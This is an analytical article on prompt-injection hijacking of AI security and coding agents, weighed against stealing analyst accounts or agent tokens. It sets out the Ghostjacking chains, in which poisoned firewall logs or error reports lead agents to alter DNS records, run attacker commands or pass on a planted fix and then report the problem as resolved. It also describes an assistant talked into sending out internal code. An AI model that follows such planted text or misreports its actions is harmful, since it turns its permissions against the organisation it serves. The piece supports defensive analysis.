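# What attackers gain from hijacking a security agent compared with stealing an analyst's credentials

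## Security agents, analyst accounts and the confused deputy

A security agent uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to investigate alerts for an organisation's security team. Some agents only report what they find. Others also have response permissions, which let them change things during an incident, for example by cutting a computer off from the network, disabling an employee's account or blocking an address at the firewall. An intruder who plants the right text in material that such an agent reads may be able to make it use those permissions on the intruder's behalf. But an intruder can also get the same powers by the older method of stealing the login of a human analyst who holds them, and one who already controls a machine inside the network has other options too. So a demonstration that someone can hijack a security agent does not settle whether an intruder would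 gain by doing it.

### What a security team controls

The team and its tools are called a security operations centre, or SOC. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide for people who run SOCs, defines a SOC as the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response". The wider organisation gives the SOC its authority over other departments' machines, ideally through a charter that executives sign. Most organisations generate more data than their SOC could ever process, which explains much of the appeal of automation.

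The security information and event management platform, or SIEM, gathers this data. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), it collects logs from across the network and applies rules and filters to them. It raises an alert when something looks wrong. A log is a running record of events. A web server, for instance, typically writes a line for every request, with the time, the address the visitor requested and the name the visitor's browser gave for itself. The SIEM generally changes nothing on the machines it monitors, but anyone who controls it decides what the SOC notices.

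Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each machine, records activity there and carries out commands from a central console. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the manual page for one widely used product, lists the commands an analyst can give. Analysts can isolate a machine, which cuts it off from the network except for its link to the console. They can stop it from running any program without a Microsoft-issued signature. They can also open a remote shell and run scripts on it, which gives them close to full control of the machine. Isolating a machine requires a particular role and access to its device group. The console records the isolation, and an analyst can reverse it at any time.

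The identity platform decides who may sign in to what. During an incident, an administrator can use it to disable an account, disable the devices registered to that account and revoke its refresh tokens (stored credentials that let someone stay signed in without re-entering a password), as Microsoft describes for its Entra ID platform. Firewalls and the settings that control where an organisation's web addresses lead are usually managed in separate products, each with its own permissions.

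### One alert, handled by a person and by an agent

Suppose an outsider sends a web server a request containing commands meant for the database behind it. The server logs the request, the log goes to the SIEM, and a rule match puts an alert in the queue. An analyst opens it and looks for other requests from the same source. In the EDR console they find that the server started an unfamiliar program a minute later. They isolate the server, disable the account the program ran under, block the source at the firewall and write a note. The analyst takes each step under their own login, and each tool checks that their role allows it.

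Some of this work was automated before language models existed. A security orchestration, automation and response platform (SOAR) follows playbooks, which set in advance the response to a given event, such as isolating the machine that caused it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly tuned SOAR may significantly disrupt an organisation's services. Microsoft has also added device isolation to Defender's automatic responses. An intruder can trigger a playbook by causing the event it responds to, but cannot use written instructions to change the resulting action, because playbooks don't interpret prose.

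A security agent handles the same alert in another way. Software puts the alert and some related log lines into a prompt, along with the SOC's instructions. The model replies with a request, say for the list of programs that ran on the server. The surrounding software carries out the request with the agent's own credential and adds the result to the prompt, and the loop goes on until the model reaches a verdict. What happens then depends on the grade of agent:

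- An agent that summarises gives the analyst an account of what happened, or a label such as "benign".
- An agent that recommends also proposes a response, which a person then carries out with their own login.
- An agent that acts holds response permissions itself and can isolate the server.

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's Salesforce poster at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, reports that SOCs are now installing agents at every stage of the work, up to autonomous response. The most important distinction here is between agents that recommend and agents that act. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which proposes a general scale of autonomy for AI agents, makes much the same distinction, noting that once agents act, failures become "actions rather than advice".

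*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a level of autonomy for security work at which the machine prepares an action and executes it only after a person approves that particular action. Such an agent still belongs with those that act, because it holds the permission itself and the person can only approve or block its use. Under the framework, the approver should see the evidence and form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. If the approver reads only the agent's summary, an intruder who can influence the summary can also influence the approval.

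### Why logs can carry instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the AI system, only a way to write something it will later process. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

Logs are especially vulnerable to planted text because attackers write some of their contents. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the fields that an attacker fills in: requested web addresses, browser names, the contents of submitted forms, the domain names that a machine looks up, email headers and attempted usernames. A failed login usually leaves a record of the username, which can be any text that someone on the internet types. Someone who plants text in a web page or document has to hope that the right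 system will fetch it, but any probe leaves a log record by design, and that record goes to the SOC because it looks hostile. The same request can contain both the attack and text meant to excuse it.

Blocking a malicious request does not help much either if an agent later reads it in the logs. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 on tests by the startup Tenet in which a firewall blocked such a request and logged it word for word. An agent later read the entry while reviewing the event, followed the instructions in it and changed the organisation's settings.

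Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who can send traffic to public services and knows that a language model reads the results, but has no credentials, no access to the internal network and no sight of the prompt. Their analyst model had no tools and could only label events, summarise them or recommend a response. The attacker can still benefit from a "benign" label on a real attack, a summary that leaves the attack out or a recommendation to do nothing, any of which can delay the human response. In their tests on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, the success rate of such attempts ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the kind of text, the task and the defence.

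An attacker's text may not reach the agent intact, however, because real logging systems truncate fields, reformat them and drop some altogether. Pandey and Bhujang concede that their synthetic logs leave this out. Seymour starts from the same problem and catalogues which attacker-written fields pass through a production SIEM to an agent. An intruder with a foothold on a machine has more options, since they can often choose the names of files and programs there and write whole log entries.

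### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write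 and the billing information was lost.

The customer never acquired the compiler's licence, but only supplied a name to which the compiler applied its own authority. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler served two masters, with authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority it meant to use for which job. He also notes that the code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence. The same could easily happen to a security agent. An agent that has summarised logs harmlessly for a year becomes a useful target for attackers once it is connected to the EDR console, even if nobody changes the model or its instructions.

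*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls what made this possible ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone permitted to enter. The compiler could write to the billing file without choosing which authority to use. If it had needed to choose a key, it could have used the customer's key for the customer's output, and the write would have failed. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a file and carries the right to use it, so nobody can name a file to a program without also handing over that right. Miller and colleagues caution that a deputy that tries every key it holds until one works is as easy to confuse as before.

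A typical security agent is in the same position as the compiler. It sends its credential with every tool call, whatever prompted the call. The EDR console confirms that the agent is allowed to isolate a given server, but it cannot detect that the instruction came from a username field.

Hardy could fix his compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C asks whether anyone can fix a language model in the same sense. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which does not publish most of its staff's surnames. SQL injection, the attack on the web server in the example above, also passes off data as commands. But a database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers can specify in advance which part of a query is data, and the engine will never execute that part. A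 language model has no such distinction to enforce, because all of its input is one sequence of text from which it predicts the next piece. Training a model to prefer its operator's instructions, or marking the untrusted passages, adds a distinction on top of a mechanism that has none. David C concludes that models are "inherently confusable" deputies and that designers should limit what a confused one can do.

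His premise about the mechanism is hard to dispute. His forecast is less certain, and he says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly solve the problem. Training may still make models reliable enough for some purposes without any hard boundary inside them. Pandey and Bhujang's results fit his view for the one model they tried. When they marked every log field as untrusted data, the average success rate of attacks fell, but not to zero.

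David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model and passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The compiler example supports the same rule, which is severe for a SOC because the attacker writes much of the log and has no privileges. An agent that reads raw logs could therefore hold no response permissions. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the rule's author as conceding that it would "massively limit" what agents can do. A SOC that wants an agent to both read hostile logs and respond to them has to break the rule, or at least put something between the reading and the acting.

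### Hijacking an agent and stealing its key

David C judges the impact of a prompt injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That upper limit is sensible to plan for, but a hijack will often achieve less.

An agent credential is the key or token an agent uses to authenticate to its tools. An intruder who steals it can send commands directly to the EDR console, as often and in whatever order they like, from any location the console accepts, until someone revokes the credential. An intruder who hijacks the agent never holds the credential and may never see the result of the action they want. They have to get text in front of the model, the model has to follow it, the agent's software has to offer the action, and any approval gate has to let it through.

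When attackers hijack a security agent, their commands really do come from the agent, which is acting within its permissions. Tenet, which calls its version of the attack "ghostjacking", emphasizes this. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the attack runs "entirely on actions the AI was authorized to take", and so never trips an alarm. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a SOC can also set alerts on permitted actions.

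### Four starting positions

How much a hijack is worth depends on what the intruder could have done without it, and therefore on what they hold beforehand. Call this the starting position. The added gain of a hijack is what it gives the intruder beyond the best option already open to them from there:

added gain = value of the best plan that uses a hijack − value of the best plan that does not

A plan's value has to account for the chance that it fails or exposes the intruder. If the difference is zero or negative, the intruder is better off leaving the agent alone.

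An attacker with no access to an organisation's systems can only send things to it from outside, like the attacker in Pandey and Bhujang's experiments. Instead of hijacking the security agent, such an attacker could try any other attack open to an outsider, including phishing an analyst for a password.

An intruder who compromises one host controls that machine and perhaps whatever it can reach. In a talk at Black Hat Asia, Nakajima (2026) started with an attacker who controlled a Windows computer. The computer was connected to a forensic tool operated by an AI agent, and a Linux system was reachable over the network. Such tools often run with high privileges, so the agent may be able to do things on other machines that the intruder cannot.

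An intruder who takes over a security analyst's account can log in as the analyst and use any sessions and API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) that the account can create. If the analyst can isolate servers, the intruder can too. Getting an agent to do it helps the intruder only if the agent's action draws less attention or the agent has permissions in a tool where the analyst has none.

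An intruder with an agent's credential can already call the agent's tools directly, and so has even less reason to manipulate the model. But if the tools accept that credential only from the agent's own server, hijacking the agent may be the only way to use its permissions.

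## What stolen analyst accounts and compromised hosts already give an intruder

Companies that respond to break-ins publish what they find, so there is plenty of evidence about what intruders can do without hijacking an agent. Most also sell defences against the break-ins they describe, so their reports are probably more reliable on how a particular intrusion worked than on how common such intrusions are.

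### One compromised host

An intruder who can run programs on one machine can read whatever its user can read, copy passwords and sessions stored there, and open the shared folders the user's account can open. With administrator rights, they can also tamper with the machine's EDR software. But they can't send commands to other machines, and tampering with the EDR software on a laptop doesn't affect the copy on the payroll server.

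For some crimes, one machine is enough. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, describes Chatty Spider, a criminal group that steals data from law firms. The group takes data only from the first machine it enters and the network shares that machine can reach, and it often finishes in under an hour. In one case, a caller persuaded an employee of an American firm to grant remote access to their workstation. Less than three minutes later, the intruder started a file-transfer program, which the firewall blocked. Ten seconds after that, they opened Google Drive and soon began copying files to it, though CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before the copying was complete. An intruder like this has little use for a security agent's response permissions, and at most might want the agent to overlook them for an hour.

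Most ransomware crews need to move from the first machine they compromise towards more valuable ones. CrowdStrike calls the time an intruder takes to do this "breakout time". For criminal intrusions the average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The average presumably covers only intruders who did move on, so it doesn't measure how many fail to.

To move to a second machine, an intruder needs an open network path to it and either a credential it accepts or a flaw in its software. *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025), by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, recommends ways to limit these openings. UNC3944 is Mandiant's name for a criminal group better known as Scattered Spider. The guide recommends that organisations refuse network logins from accounts that exist only on one machine, block the protocols that administrators use for remote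 control, and let only hardened workstations reach management consoles. An intruder may never leave the first machine in an organisation that has done all this, but can move on with almost no effort where every machine shares the same administrator password.

EDR software usually exposes intruders on a host, followed by the unusual logins and connections they make when they try to leave. Detection has become harder because intruders now rely less on malicious programs that the software can recognise. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020, so defenders increasingly have to judge whether somebody is using a legitimate tool for a bad purpose. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* reports that intruders in its 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

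A single compromised host can lead to a ransomware attack without any security agent being involved. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 investigation in which one group infected a machine through a fake software update and a second group began working on it about 70 minutes later. The second group destroyed the victim's backups and spread ransomware across its Windows servers and the servers that managed its virtual machines. But an intruder who starts from one host still has to gain access to each further machine, and somebody could notice each attempt.

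### What an analyst account opens

An analyst account removes most of that work, because the EDR console already reaches every machine that runs the software. Besides using the isolation and remote-shell commands described earlier, an intruder with console access can read detections and so learn what the SOC has noticed, including any of the intruder's own activity. With the right role, the intruder can also change policy, for instance by telling the software to ignore a certain folder or by switching off a protection. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target*, in which another EDR vendor describes attacks on itself and its customers, confirms that criminals want console access to disable protections, alter configurations and suppress detections.

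Scattered Spider is the best-documented abuser of such accounts. Microsoft, which calls the group Octo Tempest, described it in 2023 as native English speakers who break into companies for money and take over the accounts of security staff. The group used those accounts to turn off security products. It also used the victims' EDR and device-management tools to allow its malicious software, install remote-control programs and steal files that contained credentials. It changed the rules on security employees' mailboxes to delete warning emails from vendors automatically, so that staff would not find out.

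Microsoft also published an incident-response case study about the same group. The intruders took control of the EDR and device-management platforms, opened remote shells on machines across the organisation and used them to deploy their tools. They then used the device-management system to weaken security settings and deliver malicious programs. Microsoft says that machines with its antivirus enabled or its EDR software installed still detected and blocked the ransomware at the end of the attack. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but the case suggests that controlling a security console doesn't guarantee that an intruder can run ransomware on every machine.

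In 2023, attackers using BlackCat, a ransomware service whose operators rent it to other criminals, got into a victim's security console, according to Cybersecurity Help's summary of an investigation by the security company Sophos. They ran commercial remote-access programs and opened the victim's LastPass password vault through a browser extension. From the vault they took a one-time code for Sophos Central, the console that manages Sophos products. There they changed security policies and disabled Tamper Protection, which stops someone on a machine from switching off its defences. They then encrypted the victim's systems and 39 storage accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform.

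However, the attackers needed other credentials besides their access to the security console. WaterISAC's *BlackCat Ransomware Gang Using Sphynx Encryptor to Target Azure Instances* (2023), a notice to water utilities, explains that the policy changes let the attackers run the encryption program on the victim's network, but that they reached the Azure storage with a different stolen credential. TechRadar's *Azure cloud storage hacked with stolen Microsoft accounts* adds that they had embedded the Azure key in the ransomware itself.

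Single sign-on, where one login opens many applications, can supply several of those credentials at once. Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks* quotes Mandiant's 2024 finding that the group had entered CrowdStrike's platform, the password vault CyberArk, the virtual-machine manager vCenter and several cloud services, in many cases with stolen credentials for applications behind single sign-on. The article doesn't describe anything the group did inside the CrowdStrike platform, so it is evidence of entry but not of abuse. Anvilogic's *UNC3944 Expands Cyber Operations to SaaS Platforms for Data Theft* (2024) quotes Mandiant's finding that the group compromised an account with enough rights in Okta, a single sign-on product, and then assigned that account to every application the organisation had connected to Okta.

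Few analysts hold that much power, and sensible organisations limit what each one can do. In the 2023 profile, Microsoft advises customers to restrict who can use the remote shell or change the list of permitted files, even among people with security roles, and to grant critical roles only for a limited time, after a fresh identity check. Mandiant recommends that a second administrator approve changes in Intune, Microsoft's device-management product. Under these rules, an intruder who steals a junior analyst's login may get little more than a view of the alerts. That would still help the intruder stay hidden, but it is far less access than Scattered Spider had. Analyst accounts therefore vary in value about as much as security agents do, and any comparison has to say which permissions each one holds.

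### How intruders obtain these accounts, and how often

For an intruder with no access to an organisation, much depends on how hard it is to get an analyst's account. The group Scattered Spider prefers to get accounts by telephone. According to Microsoft, members research an employee closely enough to imitate how that person speaks, then call the help desk and ask for a password reset or a new second factor (the code or device a user needs besides the password). They have also used a manager's compromised account to approve their own requests.

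CrowdStrike's *Defending Against CORDIAL SPIDER and SNARKY SPIDER with Falcon Shield* describes intruders who phone employees, pose as IT support, and send them to a copy of the company's login page. The page captures the password and the session token, a stored proof that the user has already passed every login check. Someone with a valid token usually doesn't need the second factor.

Such calls are becoming more common. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) counts twice as many intrusions through voice phishing in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. One of the two groups, Snarky Spider, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Its targets were business applications, not security consoles, but the technique could also be used on security analysts. Analysts are presumably harder to fool than most employees, but the help desk staff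 who reset their passwords may not be.

Intruders can also buy access. In 2025, SentinelOne described a mature market on long-running criminal forums such as XSS, Exploit and RAMP, where sellers openly advertise access to EDR platforms and buyers ask for it. Some of the trade has moved to private messaging, with Telegram bots that automate sales. The cheapest source is passwords harvested from infected computers by programs called infostealers. If a company has reused one of those passwords for its security tools, the buyer gets access to the console as well. Inside help costs more, and some groups have offered employees of targeted companies $20,000 or more for it.

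Some of this trade teaches intruders how to evade security software but gives them no control over anybody else's machines. SentinelOne describes services where criminals privately test malware against several EDR products, and the Nitrogen ransomware group, which impersonates real companies to buy genuine licences from careless resellers. The $20,000 is an advertised offer for assistance in general, not the recorded price of a console login, but it gives a rough idea of what some groups will pay for a reliable way in. Planting text in a log costs next to nothing by comparison, so a hijack is worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed, as long as a failed attempt doesn't expose something the intruder cares about.

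Published figures on how often intruders use valid accounts differ widely, mainly because they count different things:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek, on Mandiant's 2025 investigations | 9% | Intrusions that began with stolen credentials |
| CrowdStrike | 35% | Cloud incidents in 2025 that involved abuse of valid accounts |
| Google Cloud | 83% | Compromises in its cloud report that rested on identity compromise |

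The first figure comes from SecurityWeek's summary of *M-Trends 2026*, in which software exploits lead with 32%. It covers only how intruders first got in, so someone who entered through a software flaw and then spent a week using stolen administrator passwords would count as an exploit case. The second figure, from the *2026 Global Threat Report*, covers only cloud incidents, not all intrusions. The third, from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026*, uses a broader category that seems to include voice phishing and the theft of tokens from connected applications. Together they support the view that intruders commonly use stolen identities, especially in the cloud. None of them separates security analysts from other employees, so they don't show how often an intruder gains access to an EDR console.

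### What exposes a stolen account

Most warnings concern the sign-in or the steps just before it. Microsoft lists three alerts that commonly appear during Scattered Spider attacks: "impossible travel" (two sign-ins from places too far apart for the time between them), sign-in details that don't match the user's habits, and an anomalous session token. Mandiant tells defenders to watch for sign-ins from unusual locations, including commercial proxy and VPN services, and for one phone or authenticator app registered to several users. The rules CrowdStrike considers critical against the group include alerts for an administrator deleting someone's second factor, a temporary access pass being added to an account, and a user being given the highest administrator role.

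These alerts work because the intruder has to impersonate the analyst from a different computer, probably in a different location and often with a newly registered phone. Microsoft's *Protecting customers from Octo Tempest attacks across multiple industries* (2025) describes software that combines such signals with others and automatically disables accounts that appear compromised. An intruder who has bought an analyst's login may therefore lose it within minutes of using it.

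Skilled intruders prepare for these alerts. Scattered Spider replayed tokens that already showed a passed second-factor check. It also enrolled its own computers in the victim's device-management system and added its own locations to the list that the sign-in rules trust. Each measure leaves a record, such as a new device or a changed rule, but somebody has to look for it.

After signing in, an intruder leaves evidence in the console. Microsoft advises defenders to look for recent additions to the EDR software's exclusions and to review any scripts that remove machines from its protection. SentinelOne watches for anomalous console access and for unusual use of the tokens that attach new machines to a customer's account, and it revokes what it finds. An intruder with the right role can suppress detections of their own activity, and Scattered Spider has also joined, recorded and transcribed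 its victims' incident-response calls. This makes the account unusually useful for avoiding detection, as long as nobody questions the sign-in. Hijacking an agent involves no sign-in by the intruder, so it would set off none of the identity alerts.

### Stolen agent credentials

A stolen agent credential belongs to software, so there is no employee to call and usually no second factor. In *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines*, Mandiant's ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues (2025) set separate rules for protecting and monitoring API keys, access tokens and the accounts that programs use. They added this guidance in November 2025, after Salesforce warned about connected applications from another company, Gainsight.

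The clearest case so far, in August 2025, involved an AI agent, though not one that did security work. Drift, a chat agent from Salesloft, talks to visitors on corporate websites. Customers connect it to their Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and support records. The connection relies on OAuth tokens, which let an application act in an account without the owner signing in each time. Intruders whom Google tracks as UNC6395 stole these tokens and, Krebs on Security (2025) reports, used them to take large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August, without exploiting any flaw in Salesforce.

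Austin Larsen, a principal threat analyst at Google, said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected and that the thieves automated the work with a Python program, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national incident-response team, reports in *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) that the thieves also sought keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The records they copied included customers' support cases, and people do paste such secrets into support tickets. According to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, stolen Drift tokens also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

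Because the thieves held the tokens, they didn't have to trick the chatbot, and they could repeat the process for one customer after another. Someone who stole tokens from a company that supplies security agents might be able to isolate machines or disable accounts at many organisations in the same way, wherever the consoles accept the token from any address. This is an extrapolation, because Drift's tokens did not have those permissions.

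The theft also took time to become public. Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect the two applications, but did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. Google's public warning followed on 26 August, eighteen days after the earliest known theft. The alerts about a person's travel or a new phone don't apply to a token, and a query made with one looks at first like the application doing its job. The source of the connection can reveal an intruder, as can queries that the application doesn't normally make. Larsen told affected organisations to check their Salesforce logs for both unusual logins and unusual queries, though the intruders had tried to make that harder by deleting their query jobs. He warned that the data might already have been taken by the time the companies revoked the tokens.

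## Authority without a login

Most of the warnings that catch a stolen account come when the intruder signs in with it. The best-known argument for hijacking a security agent instead is that the intruder never signs in at all. It has three premises:

1. The agent reads text that the intruder wrote.
2. The agent holds response permissions.
3. The tools check which account is calling and what that account may do, but not where the idea for the action came from.

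If all three hold, and the model follows the planted text, a tool will carry out an action the intruder chose even though the intruder has never authenticated to it. Park, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, makes much the same argument about agents that work with databases in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*. He calls the pattern "return-to-tool", after an older technique in which an attacker who can't bring new code into a program strings together pieces it already contains. In his example, a support agent reads a customer's ticket and then posts authentication tokens from the company's production database in a public comment thread, using its own account, its approved tools and the privileges the company gave it.

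### From a blocked request to a changed record

Barak Sternberg, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov of Tenet presented the fullest public demonstration of the argument, Ghostjacking, at DEF CON on 9 August 2026. They attacked agents that work with three commercial platforms. One platform, Cloudflare, filters hostile requests before they reach a company's website and can also manage the company's domain name system (DNS) records, which tell other computers where to find the site.

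SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the Cloudflare attack. The attacker sends the website a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block, and fills the browser-name field with text that imitates a security scanner's report of a fault in the DNS records. The firewall blocks the request and logs it, including that field. Later, somebody asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent fetches the log, and its model reads the planted text alongside the genuine entries. The model treats the false finding as a fault to fix and calls a Cloudflare tool that can change settings. The agent's credential permits DNS changes, so Cloudflare accepts them.

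The agent changes one record and adds another, which lets the attacker receive the company's web traffic and email. It then reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. The attacker doesn't need to see that report, because the incoming traffic would show that the attack worked.

The attack still depends on a login, but one that the company completed earlier on the agent's behalf. The demonstration used Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, which already had permission to read Cloudflare's firewall records and change Cloudflare's settings. Somebody has to set up and authorise those connections.

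Tenet measured its success rate on another programming agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6. The attack worked nine times out of ten, and Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the test used the configuration Cloudflare recommends. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The rate also applies only if someone asks the agent about blocked requests and the planted entry is among those it fetches.

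An outsider normally can't see how a company has instructed its agent, which makes it harder to write text that will hijack it. Tenet used one AI session to devise the attack and a second as the target. Whenever the target refused, its refusal revealed wording that it would accept. An outsider would not see refusals from a company's agent, but could rehearse against a private copy of Cursor or Claude Code, which anyone can get. Rehearsal would be less useful against an agent that a SOC has built with private instructions.

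Tenet has so far shown all this only in tests, and PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes every reported Ghostjacking attack as a controlled laboratory test. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents and chose the test conditions, so its results are better evidence that the attack is possible than of how an average company would fare. Criminals do use the general technique, though. In March 2026 Mandiant responded to intrusions involving a group it calls UNC6780, which used prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

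It's much less clear how many companies have an agent set up this way. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare configuration, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. *Межсетевой экран заблокировал атаку — а потом сам её и провёл* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives Tenet's larger estimate of more than 15,000 organisations, about 300 times the number of known cases. Tenet extrapolated it from 73 public documents about 48 companies. Infosecurity Magazine calls half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable, but its figures are for how many of those companies use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), and a company can use either without letting an agent change anything.

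### The Datadog and Sentry attacks

Tenet's other two demonstrations reached the agent through error reports instead of firewall logs. Datadog collects logs and performance data from companies' systems. Companies put a Datadog key in their web pages so that visitors' browsers can send in errors, and anybody can copy it from the page's source. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys. An attacker can use one to submit a false urgent alert that includes a supposed fix. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the suggested command, which downloaded and ran the attacker's software. In the laboratory, Tenet obtained cloud credentials and the contents of environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep passwords.

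The attacker does present a key here, but it is a public one that only lets them submit reports. The cloud credentials at the end matter more to the argument. An intruder who uses them from their own computer is signing in with stolen credentials, which can trigger any alert designed to detect that. So in this case the hijack gets the intruder in without a login, but the result is ordinary credential theft.

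Sentry collects error reports from software, and it too relies on an identifier that companies routinely publish. Tenet found nearly 2,400 of these identifiers. Tenet's earlier Agentjacking attack also used false Sentry reports and needed no stolen credentials, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Ghostjacking added a second agent to the chain. Cursor queried Sentry about an error, and Sentry's own agent, Seer, analysed the false report and returned the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then ran the fix. Antipov points out that Cursor never received the attacker's original text.

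Letting one agent read logs and another make changes is the obvious defence against the Cloudflare attack, but that separation did not stop the Sentry attack, in which the agent that made changes read only Seer's analysis. The premise that the agent reads the intruder's text should therefore include text that another model derived from it.

None of the three demonstrations used an agent built for a SOC, and none showed an agent isolating a host or disabling an account. Cursor and Claude Code are programming tools that people had also used on logs. Tenet says the same pattern exists where companies connect Splunk, a widely used SIEM, to a system that builds software, but that is a claim about the design, which the demonstrations did not test. Still, no step in the Cloudflare attack depends on the action being a DNS change, so an EDR console that accepts isolation commands from the agent's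 account would presumably accept an attacker's command in the same way.

### The checks an intruder avoids

Besides the password, second factor and location alerts described earlier, a security console may check that the organisation manages the person's computer.

An agent doesn't go through these checks each time it calls a tool. Okta, which sells identity software, says that AI agents authenticate with API keys, OAuth tokens and service account credentials. Some agents instead act on an employee's behalf, using access the employee granted after passing the checks. Either way, an attacker who hijacks the agent uses an authentication that has already succeeded.

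An intruder can do the same with a stolen session token, so a stolen password is the wrong thing to compare a hijack with:

| Check | Stolen password | Stolen session token | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Intruder enters it | Analyst has already entered it | Intruder doesn't need it |
| Second factor | Intruder must get past it | Analyst has usually passed it already | Intruder doesn't need it |
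| Device check | Can stop the intruder | Can stop the intruder if the console repeats it for each session | Agent runs on its usual machine |
| Location alert | Likely | Possible | Unlikely, as the agent connects from its usual address |
| Permission check | Applies to the analyst's account | Applies to the analyst's account | Applies to the agent's account |

As far as signing in goes, the only difference is that an intruder with a stolen token moves the session to another computer, while a hijacked agent's session stays where it was. This gives hijacking the greatest advantage at organisations that tie sessions to particular devices or addresses, where a stolen token may be useless. At an organisation that does neither, a stolen token avoids nearly as many sign-in checks as a hijack, and it also lets the intruder choose each command and see the result.

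Attackers can also exploit an agent's existing access without prompt injection. Okta describes an incident at a developer platform where an employee had connected a corporate account to an outside AI tool without the IT department's knowledge. When attackers compromised the tool, the connection gave them access to internal systems, including API keys and tokens. As with the Drift theft, they didn't have to exploit a flaw in the platform itself or manipulate a model.

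An intruder may also supply a credential for an account they control. Help Net Security describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal AI assistant for managing code that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. They gave it an access token for their own repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company's network rules allowed connections to GitHub, so the assistant copied sensitive internal code and sent it to the testers. Tenet found a comparable flaw in the Claude Desktop application, which Anthropic has since fixed. A poisoned document could contain a token from the attacker's own environment, and the gateway controlling outgoing connections accepted it and let data out. The attackers didn't need a login belonging to the victim in either case, but they did need some way to reach the model. Mandiant's testers could apparently talk to the assistant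 directly, which somebody outside the company usually can't do.

### Agents that can't act, and tools that check more

The argument assumes that the agent holds response permissions, and this is the premise most likely to be false. Many security agents only read alerts or recommend a response, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many can act. IANS Research recommends that agents that read logs and alerts be read-only, with no access to identity systems, DNS or production systems. Jessica Hebenstreit, one of its experts, says that organisations aren't ready for a fully autonomous SOC because of attacks like Ghostjacking. In a SOC that follows IANS's advice, the simple form of the argument fails, because the tool will reject the agent's request however persuasive the planted text was.

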